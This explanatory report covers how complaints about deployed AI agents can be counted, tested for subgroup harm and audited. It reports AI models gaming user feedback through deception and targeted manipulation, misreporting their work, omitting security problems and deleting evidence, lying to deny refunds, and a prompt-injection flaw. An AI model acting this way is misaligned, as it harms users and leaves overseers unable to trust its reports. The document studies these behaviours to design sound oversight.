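Publicity can raise the ratio even when every complaint is true. Suppose that 40 users of the new version lose files, but only 12 of them would normally complain, and 360 other users complain about other problems. File loss then accounts for 12 of 372 complaints, or 3.2%. If the share for the other versions is 2%, the ratio is 1.6, too low to count as a signal. Then a news site reports that the new version deletes files, and the other 28 users complain too. The share rises to 10% and the ratio to 5, but the other versions may have just as many users who lost files and did not complain.

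Drug researchers call a rise in reports caused by publicity the notoriety effect. Its effect on the ratio depends on how specific the publicity is. A story that the new version is terrible might increase complaints of every kind about it, and these increases would largely cancel out. A story that the new version deletes files increases one kind of complaint about one version, and the method can't correct for that.

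*Review of Statistical Methodologies for Detecting Drug–Drug Interactions Using Spontaneous Reporting Systems* describes two related patterns. In the ripple effect, publicity about one drug increases reports about similar drugs. If the story about deleted files also prompted 60 more complaints about the other versions, their share would rise to 3.9% and the ratio would fall from 5 to about 2.5. In the Weber effect, reports about a drug increase for its first two years on the market and then decline. If agent users behave the same way, complaints about an old version could decline because its users have got used to its faults or stopped bothering to report them.

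One defence is to count only the complaints that arrived before the publicity. Caster and colleagues did this with Pandemrix, ending their count on 15 August 2010 because media attention can greatly increase reporting. With agents, this period may be very short. Developers were posting about deleted files within days of GPT-5.6's release, and anyone who saw those posts had a reason to check their own files.

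But publicity is a problem only when comparing complaint numbers. If the aim is to find people who have been harmed, a story that brings forward 28 more of them helps. A lack of complaints after the story is also more reassuring, because users who know about a fault are more likely to notice and report it.

### Does an agent harm some groups more than others?

An agent could work well on average but badly for some groups, such as people who use it in Spanish. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that looks for such groups as complaints arrive. The test starts from a reference population of everyone who could have had the problem, such as all users of an agent or everyone who applied to a bank for a loan. The people who run the test must know each group's share of this population. They then check whether the group's share of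 complaints is above a threshold of β times its share of the population.

Suppose that Spanish-speaking users make up 8% of an agent's users and the developer sets β at 1.75. The test then asks whether they send more than 14% of the complaints. If so, they may suffer more harm, or they may just complain more. To separate these explanations, Dai and colleagues use the report-to-incidence ratio, which is the number of reports divided by the number of harms. The argument has three steps:

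1. A group's share of complaints divided by its share of users equals its complaint rate divided by the average complaint rate.
2. A complaint rate is a harm rate multiplied by a report-to-incidence ratio. The result of step 1 therefore equals the group's relative risk (its harm rate divided by the average harm rate) multiplied by its report-to-incidence ratio divided by the average one.
3. If the result of step 1 is at least β, and the group's report-to-incidence ratio is at most b times the average, the relative risk must be at least β ÷ b.

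Dai and colleagues give an example in which b is 1.25, meaning that no group's report-to-incidence ratio is more than 1.25 times the average. If a group's share of reports is at least 1.75 times its share of the population, its relative risk is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25, or 1.4, so its members suffer harm at least 40% more often than average. The developer can work this out without knowing how many harms go unreported, as long as it knows how much more readily one group reports them than the rest.

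The developer will want to check the results after each complaint, but frequent checking makes a false alarm more likely. One version of the test deals with this by placing imaginary bets. It starts with a stake of $1 for each group and bets that the next complaint will come from that group. With a threshold of 14%, one possible bet multiplies the stake by 1.86 if the complaint comes from a Spanish-speaking user and by 0.86 if it doesn't. If these users send exactly 14% of complaints, the average multiplier is 0.14 × 1.86 + 0.86 × 0.86 = 1, so the stake stays the same on average. The chance that it will ever reach $290 is then at most 1 in 290. A developer that tests 29 groups and raises the alarm at $290 therefore has at most a 10% chance of ever wrongly singling out a group, however often it checks. The real test also adjusts the size of its bets as complaints come in.

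### Vaccines and mortgages

Dai and colleagues first tried the test on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and fed in the reports in the order the US reporting system received them in 2021. With β at 2, the betting version flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March, after 61 reports. It flagged boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports, just as regulators were extending the vaccine to 12-year-olds. Later research confirmed that young men were at the greatest risk.

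The test might have found this pattern sooner than researchers did, but Dai and colleagues already knew to look for myocarditis. Anyone running it in 2021 would first have had to suspect myocarditis from doctors' accounts of individual cases.

Some reports of myocarditis may also have been mistaken, so Dai and colleagues derived another limit that allows for false reports:

group's harm rate ≥ (β − f) ÷ (t − f)

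Here t is the reporting rate among harmed members of the group and f is the rate among unharmed members, each divided by the population's average reporting rate. The formula requires t to be larger than f. If t is 2, f is 1 and β is 1.5, at least half the group has suffered harm. For the vaccine, Dai and colleagues assumed that f was at most 2 in any group. Under that assumption, a group that passed the test with β at 2 must have included some real cases.

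A harder test used data on about 183,000 people whom three large US lenders had refused a mortgage in 2019, divided into 115 groups by race, sex and age. The harm was being refused despite healthy finances, as measured by debt relative to income. Nobody had complained, so Dai and colleagues simulated complaints under three assumptions about who would send them. The table shows averages for the betting version.

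| Who complains | Complaints before first alarm (β = 1.2) | Relative risk of group found | Complaints before first alarm (β = 1.8) | Relative risk of group found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly people with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone who was refused | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly people with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

In every row, the test found groups that suffered the harm much more often than average, even when most complaints came from people whose finances might have justified the refusal. But a stricter β made the test far slower, and a developer would need thousands of complaints to be confident about a group that complains much more readily than others.

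The choice of test also matters. A faster version that relies on an approximation did badly in a simulation where people with poor finances complained most. With β set to 1.6, it raised the alarm after an average of 271 complaints, but the groups it found had an average relative risk of only 1.05. One group's report-to-incidence ratio was 2.7 times the average, so a β of 1.6 guaranteed very little.

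For agents, groups that complain too little may be a bigger problem than groups that complain too much. If a group suffers twice as much harm but reports it half as readily, its share of complaints looks normal. In the experiment with silent defects, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%. If complaints followed the same pattern, beginners would have to encounter more than three times as many defects to complain as often. The test limits false alarms, but it doesn't limit the risk of missing a group like this. Many developers also won't know their users' age, race or programming skill, so they can't calculate the shares the test needs.

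### Learning from repeated reports

If several people report the same fallen tree, their reports contain information about trees that nobody has reported. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, used this idea to estimate how quickly New Yorkers report problems with street trees. The first report shows that a problem exists. The researchers then count any further reports until the city inspects the tree or a fixed time has passed:

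reporting rate = total number of further reports ÷ total time spent counting them

Suppose the city tracks 100 fallen branches that have already been reported, for five days each, and receives 100 further reports about them. That is 100 reports over 500 days of tracking, or 0.2 a day for each branch. At that rate, a fallen branch goes unreported for five days on average, and the chance that it is still unreported after 10 days is exp(−0.2 × 10), or about 14%. The city can work this out without knowing when any branch fell or how many were never reported.

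The method assumes that people report independently and at a steady rate (a Poisson process). Liu and colleagues also allowed for problems that only one person would ever report, such as a particular tree that needs pruning, and estimated that these made up about 66% of cases.

Estimated reporting times differed greatly between neighbourhoods. People took an estimated 2.2 days to report a hazardous tree in Manhattan and 4.3 days to report a comparable one in Queens. For problems with roots, sewers or sidewalks, which are harder to see, the estimates were 111 and 221 days. Some neighbourhoods reported three times as fast as others, and richer areas with more graduates tended to be faster. Counting reported problems per tree would not have revealed this, because neighbourhoods that reported quickly had, if anything, slightly fewer reported problems per tree. In Chicago, too, reporting rates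 varied greatly between neighbourhoods, and people reported open fire hydrants fastest.

Liu and colleagues checked their estimates using Tropical Storm Isaias, which hit New York on 4 August 2020, because they knew roughly when the damage had happened and so how long people took to report it. Estimated and actual delays had a correlation of only 0.20 for individual incidents, but 0.88 when they sorted incidents into 30 groups by estimated delay and compared the group averages. The method is therefore much better at showing which kinds of problem people report slowly than at estimating when a particular tree fell. People also reported slightly faster after the storm than the model predicted, perhaps partly because the city had asked them to.

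Most agent failures don't meet the assumptions. When an agent deletes one family's photographs, nobody outside the family can report it independently. Liu and colleagues say that their method doesn't easily handle private problems such as bed bugs in an apartment, where the people who might report are likely to talk to each other. But they suggest it might work for software bugs, because many people can run into the same bug. A developer could then treat a fault in an agent as the incident and each complaint about it as a repeated report.

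Even then, the developer would have to recognise that the complaints concern the same fault. Anthropic couldn't do this at first with the three faults that affected Claude in 2025. One of them also became much more common after a few weeks, so users probably didn't report it at a steady rate. Complaints aren't independent if people read about a fault online before reporting it. Someone who finds an existing complaint may also decide that another is unnecessary, which would make the reporting rate look too low.

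The method would measure how quickly users report a fault, but not what share of the people harmed by it complain. Once the developer has found the cause, it may be able to work out that share from its activity logs. If the logs show that a fault deleted 500 people's files, and 10 of those people complained, the capture rate was 2%. The developer could use this figure to interpret a lack of complaints about similar faults, but it would probably be too high, because faults found through complaints are ones that users were able to notice. Only checks of randomly chosen tasks would show how many faults users miss.

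## How can an agent distort the complaints made about it?

An agent's behaviour affects whether people complain about it, so a capture rate measured for one version may be wrong for the next. Training can teach an agent to keep users satisfied without treating them any better. An agent can also leave a failure out of its account of a task, or handle the complaint itself. Real products have flattered users, probably because user ratings encouraged it, and have falsely reported that work was finished. The evidence that agents learn to single out susceptible users, or knowingly deny customers refunds they are owed, comes from simulations.

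### Training on approval

An agent can reduce complaints by doing less harm or by causing users to report less of the harm it does, and training that rewards it for avoiding complaints reinforces both. The second is a form of feedback gaming, which is behaviour that improves what users say about an agent without improving how it treats them. An agent can do this without intending to deceive anyone. Training makes highly rated responses more likely, and some responses get high ratings only because the user doesn't know what went wrong.

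In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) were the first to show how harmful a model can become when trained on user feedback. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play its users and rate its replies. After each round of conversations, they trained the model towards the highest-rated replies and away from the lowest-rated ones. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

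| Type of conversation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful desire | Encourage drug use, violence or theft |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking had failed | Claim success, or put the user off the trip |
| Advice on a risky first step, such as smoking | A pleasant experience after taking the step | Leave out the drawbacks |
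| Politics | Agreement | Agree with even extreme views |

In the booking conversations, which are the most relevant to agents, the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a bad rating if the model mentioned the error, so the model learned not to mention it. A real customer would eventually find out, perhaps at the airport, but only after giving a good rating.

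Williams and colleagues also tested a more realistic mix of users in the therapy conversations, where most gave higher ratings to sound advice and a minority rewarded harmful encouragement. The model could use background information about each user to tell the two groups apart. When this minority made up only 2% of users, the model still learned to encourage their harmful desires while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the background information didn't describe them as gullible.

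An average satisfaction score can't show that an agent has started treating a small group of users differently. Suppose that 98% of users give a thumbs-up 80% of the time, both before and after training. The other 2% do so 50% of the time before training and 95% afterwards, because the agent now tells them what they want to hear. The overall rate rises from 79.4% to 80.3%, so the developer sees a slight improvement. Reading a random sample of conversations would help only if the sample was large enough to include several affected users.

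Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did no better, since the trained model scored the same as the original when 2% of users were susceptible. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harm but improved some test scores. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more. The trained model then stopped lying about bookings, but it learned to steer users away from booking at all, which left them with no booking to complain about. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

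Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward harmful replies, and they acknowledge that the setup for risky advice was unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows what training can do if such users exist, but not how many there are. The researchers argue that a small minority is enough to produce the effect, and their 2% result supports this.

### Does safety training prevent it?

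In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) found that safety training can protect a model, but not reliably. They trained 11 models on versions of the therapy, advice and politics conversations in which half of the simulated users were susceptible. They measured how much more harmful each model's replies were to susceptible users than to the others.

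In the therapy conversations, larger models treated the two groups of users more alike (a rank correlation of −0.84 between model size and the gap in treatment). In the other conversations, larger models had larger gaps, with correlations of 0.81 for advice and 0.72 for politics. This is surprising because the therapy and advice conversations were about similar problems. To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues gradually made the advice conversations more like the therapy ones. Telling the model that it was a therapist alone removed the tendency for larger models to have larger gaps. The results came close to those for therapy only when the two groups also wrote in the same style. Larger models seem to be more careful when they have an explicit reason for caution, but also better at noticing and exploiting a user who is looking for approval.

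Size alone didn't protect the models in the therapy conversations. Two medium-sized models without safety training developed gaps as large as those of the smallest safety-trained models. Eshuijs and colleagues think safety training helped because it made harmful replies rare, and their training method could reinforce only replies that a model already produced. Williams and colleagues selected the conversations with the most extreme ratings from a larger pool, so a rare harmful reply was more likely to influence training.

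Developers may not be able to identify the vulnerable models in advance. Three models from the same family all began the therapy conversations with no gap, but one ended up worse than the smaller models in the family. Most safety tests also failed to predict which models would go wrong. These results again come from simulated users, and the largest model had 14 billion parameters, so they may not carry over to the much larger models behind leading agents.

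### User ratings in real products

The clearest case from a real product is the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. OpenAI believes that this change, combined with others, weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

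Ratings also contributed to the decision to release the update, because the small trial that had reassured OpenAI measured users' ratings, along with their preferences between responses and how much they used the model. If users tend to reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will also do well in a trial that uses ratings, so the trial couldn't independently check for that bias. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it didn't separate the effect of ratings from that of the other changes.

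Meta reached a more general conclusion about ratings while developing chatbot characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe models that predict how users will react to a reply, such as whether they will give it a thumbs-up. They found these predictions unsuitable as a direct training target because of four biases:

- **Delayed feedback:** users often don't rate a clarifying question but do rate the final answer, so the predictions favour long answers over questions.
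- **Ending bias:** users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and friendly goodbyes are common.
- **Uneven ratios:** the balance of good and bad ratings differs between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model can predict ratings by recognising the use instead of judging the reply.
- **Earlier context:** the predictions depend too much on how the user felt earlier in the conversation, and too little on the latest reply.

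The bias against clarifying questions could be the most harmful for agents. In Zhou and colleagues' office tasks, agents that avoided a harmful step usually did so by stopping to ask the user. An agent trained directly on ratings might learn to ask less often before acting.

Meta still used the predicted chance of a thumbs-up, along with the predicted chance that the user would continue the conversation, to help choose training examples. It also tried predicting thumbs-down and written feedback, the signals closest to complaints, but used neither.

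Meta trained one version of its model, V12, too far toward the replies users were predicted to prefer. An automated judge trained on user conversations rated V12's replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, while a second judge, trained on internal conversations, did so only 43.7% of the time. When users tried V12, the depth of their engagement fell by 2.9%. Meta later aimed to keep such scores below 65%. Its goal throughout was engagement, so even the successful versions may not have treated users better.

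### Training against complaints

A developer can also train directly on complaints. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn et al., 2026) describes how Slingshot AI trained Ash, its mental health chatbot. One model predicts 39 aspects of how a user will behave after a reply, including whether they will complain about the chatbot. The training favours replies that score well on a weighted combination of these predictions, and an expected complaint lowers the score.

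Zhu and colleagues tested several combinations in simulated conversations before using one on real people. One combination rewarded only replies that users were likely to agree with, and penalised those they were likely to dispute. It reduced complaints by 0.29 percentage points and signs of distress by 1.80 points, but users also wrote about three fewer words per message. Zhu and colleagues conclude that users showed less distress because they were disclosing less, rather than because they felt better. Someone who looked only at complaints and distress would therefore have chosen a chatbot that people confided in less.

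Slingshot chose a broader combination of 26 signals for the real product, partly to avoid this problem. In simulation, training on that combination did not change signs of distress by a statistically significant amount, and in a live trial the chatbot trained on it kept more of its users. So a real product is already being trained against complaints, but the evidence that such training can make users say less comes from simulation.

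### Omissions in agents' final reports

People who hand a whole task to an agent often know only what it reports at the end. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, tested whether these reports mention a security problem. They gave agents based on 15 models a routine data task in a workspace where they planted untrusted code. The code was harmless, but real code of this kind could do damage. A monitor that the agents couldn't alter recorded whether the code ran.

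The planted code ran in 62 of 90 trials. In 46 of those 62, the agent showed at some point that it was aware of a risk, for example by noting that a file looked suspicious. But only 13 of the 62 final reports mentioned the problem. So in at least 33 trials, the agent recorded a concern during the task but didn't pass it on to the user.

Three of the 13 reports that mentioned the problem said that the code had not run. In one of those trials, it had run 19 times. A user who read that report would have less reason to investigate than one whose report didn't mention the problem. In another 10 trials, the agent deleted or overwrote the file that showed the code had run. It may only have been tidying up or saving its work, but anyone who looked for that evidence later would still not find it.

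The omissions don't prove that the agents meant to hide anything. The user had asked for help with data, and an agent may leave a security problem out of its report because it treats the problem as irrelevant. Some agents may also have suspected they were being tested and behaved differently. Yang and colleagues ran only six trials per model, with one basic setup, so the figures are a poor guide to how often commercial agents omit problems.

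Among the 6,623 failures of deployed agents that Mittal and colleagues collected from Reddit, 10.3% involved an agent that reported doing something it had not done. This was the fourth most common of the 23 kinds of failure. In one case, an agent reported that it had updated all 15 files, but the user found that it had left one unchanged. The collection includes only the false reports that someone discovered, because a user who believed the agent would not have complained about the false report. An agent that misreports its work more convincingly could therefore draw fewer complaints about misreporting.

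### When an agent handles the complaint

An agent that answers complaints can affect what happens after a user decides to report a problem. In one real case, Grok gave users invented ticket numbers for a review process it had no access to. In another, Cursor's support agent blamed a bug on a company policy that didn't exist. In both cases, users who complained got an answer that made further complaints seem unnecessary or pointless. Neither case shows that the agent was trying to suppress complaints.

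A post in Mittal and colleagues' collection comes closer to feedback gaming. Its anonymous author wrote that their team measured a support agent by how quickly it resolved tickets, and that the agent learned to mark tickets as resolved before customers had confirmed that their problems were fixed. This is only one account, but the mechanism is plausible because an agent rewarded for closing complaints quickly can close them early more easily than it can solve them.

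It is harder to tell from such cases whether an agent would knowingly mislead a customer, because a false answer may be an honest mistake. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) addresses this with simulations in which a model first had to show that it could work out what a company owed a customer, such as a refund to their card. The model then played a customer-service agent with a private business reason to deny the refund, but no instruction to lie. In a separate condition, it was explicitly told to deny the claim and give a false explanation. The table shows how often some of the 18 models lied to the least trusting customers.

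| Model | Business reason only | Told to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 88% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53% | 86% |

The choice of model matters a great deal, and a company that wanted its agent to turn away valid complaints could find a model that would do so. Across all 18 models, agents lied in about a quarter of cases when their only reason to lie was a business one.

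Customers' trust hardly affected how often the agents lied, but more trusting customers caught fewer of the lies. Among the 11 models that lied most, the least trusting customers caught 72% of the lies told for a business reason, and the most trusting caught 32%. Other language models played the customers and could look up the real policy, so these rates may not apply to people. In seven of the eight areas of customer service, at least 82% of the lies involved a false policy. A customer who believes the policy is real may complain about it, as Cursor's customers did, but won't report that the agent lied.

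A company that considers a complaint settled when the customer leaves satisfied can also miss broken promises. In the simulation for *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), the customer treats any clear promise from the agent as a commitment from the company, and ends the conversation once the agent has adequately addressed their expectations. The conversation can therefore end well even if nobody keeps the promise. The refund simulations avoided this problem by checking whether the agent had issued the refund.

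Agents may also influence which complaints people see. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) studies AI agents in Alibaba's customer service, where an algorithm can escalate a chat for technical or emotional reasons, and people can escalate one too. This is a sensible way to use limited staff, but such a system could overlook a brief, calm message about a privacy breach and escalate an angry one about a late parcel. An agent that summarises complaints for managers could also reduce "it paid a stranger and told me it hadn't" to "payment issue". No public case seems to confirm that either has happened with complaints about agents.

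### Floods of false complaints

People can distort complaints too. A company could send false complaints about a rival's agent, or a group of users could campaign against a change they dislike. Language models make this easier because they can write thousands of complaints that differ in wording and include convincing details. A flood of such complaints about an AI agent is also still conjecture.

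Suppose a developer receives 40 genuine complaints a day and has staff to investigate 50. If someone adds 960 false ones, and staff choose 50 of the 1,000 at random, they will investigate only about two genuine complaints. The developer might use a model to screen them. If the model rejects 95% of the false complaints and 10% of the genuine ones, 48 false and 36 genuine complaints remain. That is much better, but 84 complaints are still more than the staff can investigate, and the model has rejected four genuine ones.

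Screening out every complaint that appears machine-written would be a mistake. Someone who struggles to explain a technical problem may ask an AI assistant to write the complaint, which may make it clearer. A user's own agent might also send a valid complaint about a company's support agent.

Fabricated complaints would do the most damage to channels that promise to review each complaint individually. US banks must respond to complaints that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards to them, and a similar rule for agents would let anyone create work for a developer by inventing a problem. Reports of software flaws have the same weakness, because an expert may need hours to establish that a detailed report is wrong.

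False ratings could change how an agent treats other people if a developer uses them in training, which is a different harm from the time investigators waste on false complaints. Williams and colleagues note that some users may deliberately give feedback that encourages harmful behaviour.

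## How can complaint records be made hard for agents to game?

A complaint record is harder to game when its facts come from several sources that the agent doesn't control. In an invented example that resembles several real complaints, a woman asks an agent to free up space on her laptop. It deletes a folder of scanned family letters and tells her it removed duplicates and temporary files. Nine days later, her brother asks for one of the letters, and she discovers the folder is gone. She writes to the developer: "Your agent deleted my scans. I only asked it to clear out junk."

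### What should the record contain?

Drug regulators have already set a minimum for what a useful report must contain. ICH, the international council that sets standards for drug regulation, asks for an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, at least one suspected drug and at least one reaction or other observation. The woman's two sentences would meet an equivalent standard for AI agents if the developer can tell from her account which agent she used. Friends and relatives also count as reporters under the drug standard, so her brother could have complained instead.

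This minimum lets a regulator count a report, but it often isn't enough to explain what happened. In *Adverse event reporting practices in drug-resistant tuberculosis facilities across South Africa*, 65 of 78 reports met the minimum, but according to the study, that was not enough to judge whether the drug was to blame. *Quality of Reports on Drug Toxicity in Eudravigilance* found that 78.4% of the reports it reviewed from the EU's database didn't give the time between the drug and the reaction, and 76.2% didn't give the dose. A complaint about the deleted scans would have equivalent gaps if it left out how long the woman took to notice and how much access the agent had.

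Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, ask for three further kinds of information:

- **Activity logs:** an activity log is a record of what an agent did, written by the platform and not by the agent. It would include the woman's instruction, the files the agent read and the commands it ran.
- **System documentation:** the exact version of the model and the software around it, with a history of recent changes. A developer could then see whether complaints about deleted files began with an update.
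- **Details of tools:** what each tool allowed the agent to do, any errors, and the state of things before and after. Here that means the contents of the folder.

Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Nobody outside Microsoft could tell from the public information whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for the user's own or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. These two faults might need different fixes.

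The record should also show what the user had permitted. For *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) consulted 23 experts about reports of attacks on agents. They distinguish the autonomy a designer intended from the autonomy the agent had at each step, and the tools it could use from the tools it did use. They would also record whose identity and permissions the agent used each time. The same fields would help with ordinary mistakes. If the woman approved a clean-up script in response to a request that didn't name any files, the developer shouldn't treat her approval as consent to lose the letters.

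Her full record might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Supplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | The account holder | User |
| People harmed | The account holder and her brother | User |
| User's words | "Your agent deleted my scans. I only asked it to clear out junk." | User |
| How and when she noticed | Her brother asked for a letter nine days later | User |
| Agent | Exact model, app version and settings | Platform |
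| Instruction | "Free up some space on my laptop" | Platform |
| Permission | Access to all documents; she approved a script, but the request named no files | Platform |
| Actions | Deleted 312 files without comparing them with any others | Platform |
| Tools | Version of the file tool; folder contents before and after | Platform |
| Agent's account | "Removed duplicates and temporary files" | Agent |
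| Machine summary | "User unhappy with clean-up" | Summarising model |

The last column matters because the accounts conflict. The log shows that the agent never checked for duplicates, so its closing message was false. The machine summary leaves out the deletion. Anyone who read only the summary would file the complaint under minor dissatisfaction. Drug regulators also distinguish the person who provides the facts from the organisation that passes them on.

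The agent's written reasoning should be treated as part of the agent's own account, even though the platform stores it. It may reveal a false assumption, but Ezell and colleagues caution that such reasoning doesn't always reflect how the model reached its decision. The log can show that the agent deleted 312 files, but only the woman can say whether she wanted to keep them.

She has to supply only four of the 11 entries, because the platform fills in the technical ones.

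### Keeping the agent out of the complaint

Nobody appears to have tested a complete set of safeguards on complaints about agents. Researchers have used independent monitors in experiments with agents and have simulated triage using chatbot conversations. The ideas of random audits, keeping records with an outside party, and analyzing users' silence come from hospitals, aviation and online auctions.

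The simplest safeguard is a reporting route that the agent can't see or edit. This addresses the problem of agents that close complaints early or, like Grok, invent a review process. Separate software would receive the woman's report and give her a reference number, and the agent couldn't change, close or answer the report. The drawback is that an agent that knew about the complaint might be able to restore the files immediately, though she could also tell the agent herself.

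Even if the reporting route is meant to be separate from the agent, the agent may be able to see the complaint. An agent that manages someone's email can read the developer's reply, and one that controls their computer may see them fill in the form. The developer could send replies somewhere the agent has no access, though many people have only one email account. The agent can also prevent a complaint by convincing the user that nothing went wrong. No reporting route can stop this, so the developer needs evidence that doesn't depend on the user suspecting a problem.

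Once a user does complain, automatically attaching the activity log provides some of that evidence and addresses the problem of false or incomplete final reports. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) points out that logs can also connect an agent's behaviour to specific choices by the user, which would help settle disputes about permission.

Some reporting systems already link complaints to records of what the AI did. According to Ezell and colleagues, people who send feedback to OpenAI can include a conversation ID, which the company can use to find the relevant logs. Dai and colleagues describe a hospital scheme for reporting errors by an AI scribe, which writes up doctors' appointments. Each report combines the clinician's notes with the scribe's text and its edit history, so an analyst can compare what the scribe wrote with the clinician's corrections. The comparison might show, for example,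 that the scribe tends to make mistakes when a patient must take a drug on a schedule.

Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an agent may alter logs to hide its actions if someone has programmed or compromised it to do so. In the experiment with planted code, the researchers knew what had happened even when agents deleted the evidence, because the agents couldn't reach the monitor. A platform can make changes to its log detectable by giving each entry a digital fingerprint that depends on all the earlier entries, so that changing an old entry alters every later fingerprint.

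This technique can't show that the log was complete. An attacker who knows what the platform records can act through a channel it doesn't record. An accurate log may also be useless to the person reading the complaint. Pustozerova and colleagues give the example of a log that records a click on some region of a web page, when the reader needs to know that the click was on the "approve" button. Software can translate one into the other, but the translation is another summary that might be wrong.

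### Complaints as a held-out measure

A held-out measure is one that a developer never uses to train or select the system it measures. Complaints stop being held out once a developer rewards an agent for attracting fewer of them, which makes feedback gaming possible.

Setting aside a random fifth of the complaints would reveal whether a model had merely memorised the complaints in its training data, but it wouldn't fix this problem. An agent that had learned to keep users from complaining would probably do so with everyone, including the people whose complaints the developer had set aside. The developer needs someone to measure the harm without relying on users to notice it.

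Choosing between versions of a model by complaint rate is a weak form of training on complaints. If a developer tries several versions, releases the one with the fewest complaints and builds the next versions from it, whatever kept complaints low will tend to persist, whether that was good work or hiding mistakes. An honest agent may be at a disadvantage, because it tells users about errors they would otherwise have missed.

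*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that selecting models with a measure differs in kind from training them on it. Training can change a model until it satisfies the measure, whereas selection only chooses among existing models, so those that pass are more likely to be good if the measure is informative. The post therefore recommends using a detector of misalignment (an AI's pursuit of goals its developers don't want) to select models but never to train them.

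To see how far this argument applies to complaints, suppose a developer makes 200 versions of an agent without using complaints, tests each on users, and keeps those with few complaints.

| Type of version | Made | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Treats users well | 60 | 54 |
| Harms users, who notice and complain | 130 | 13 |
| Harms users, who don't notice | 10 | 9 |

Selection raises the share of good versions from 30% to 71%, which supports the post's argument. But it also raises the share of versions that harm users without their noticing, from 5% to 12%. A second round would remove most of the 13 versions whose harm users notice, but hardly any of the nine whose harm goes unnoticed. Selection becomes more like training as a developer runs more rounds and as each generation inherits more from the last.

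*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, argues that some measures are better used in training and others kept in reserve, and that what a developer leaves out of training determines what it can still measure. This seems the more practical position for complaints, because refusing to act on them would waste most of their value. The developer can use the woman's complaint to find and repair the fault that deleted her scans, as long as it keeps some other measure to check whether deletions have become rarer.

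### Random audits

A random audit can provide that check. The developer, or preferably someone independent, picks sessions at random and examines what the agent did in each, whether or not anyone complained. Suppose an auditor finds harm in 10 of 2,000 sessions. The calculation for a month with 100,000 sessions is:

estimated harmful sessions = 100,000 × 10 ÷ 2,000 = 500

If users sent five confirmed complaints about separate harmful sessions that month:

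capture rate = 5 ÷ 500 = 1%

This is an estimate of the whole capture rate, including harms that no user noticed. It is imprecise because the sample contains only 10 harmful sessions. The true total could plausibly be between about 240 and 920, and the capture rate between about 0.5% and 2%.

Audits are most useful when a developer repeats them. Suppose a larger service audits 20,000 of its million monthly sessions and finds 100 harmful ones, which implies 5,000 in total. The developer confirms 50 user complaints that month, again a capture rate of 1%. After an update, confirmed complaints fall to 20, but the next audit still finds about 100 harmful sessions. If harm had fallen as much as complaints, the audit would have found about 40. The capture rate has dropped to 0.4%, and the developer should find out why. The agent may have become better at concealing its mistakes, or the update may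 simply have moved the report button.

US hospitals have been audited this way. For *Adverse Events in Hospitals*, the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) randomly sampled 770 Medicare patients who had left hospital in October 2018, and reviewers checked their medical records in two stages. According to Advisory Board (2025), a healthcare research firm, 299 of the patients had suffered harm, and the inspectors then asked hospitals about 266 of the harmful events. The hospitals' own reporting and surveillance systems had missed 49% of these events, and it was unclear whether they had caught another 16%. The systems therefore caught between 35% and 51%.

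In HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, staff said they hadn't considered 46% of the missed events to be harm. The report often traces these omissions to narrow definitions of harm. A developer could make the same mistake with agents by deciding that nothing a user approved can count as harm. Its complaint records would then look reassuring, and so would an audit that used the same definition. The auditor should settle the definition before looking at the complaints, preferably without the developer.

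The hospital capture rate is far higher than 1%, but hospitals employ trained staff who watch patients. The closest equivalent for AI is Anthropic's study of disempowerment, which covered conversations rather than an agent's actions and didn't calculate a capture rate.

Auditors will miss things too, and if they overlook half of the harmful sessions, the estimated capture rate will be twice the true one. They may also miss harm that the log doesn't record, such as a stranger waiting at someone's door. Using a model as the auditor reduces the cost, but if the developer then trains the agent on the auditor's verdicts, the agent may learn to satisfy the auditor as well.

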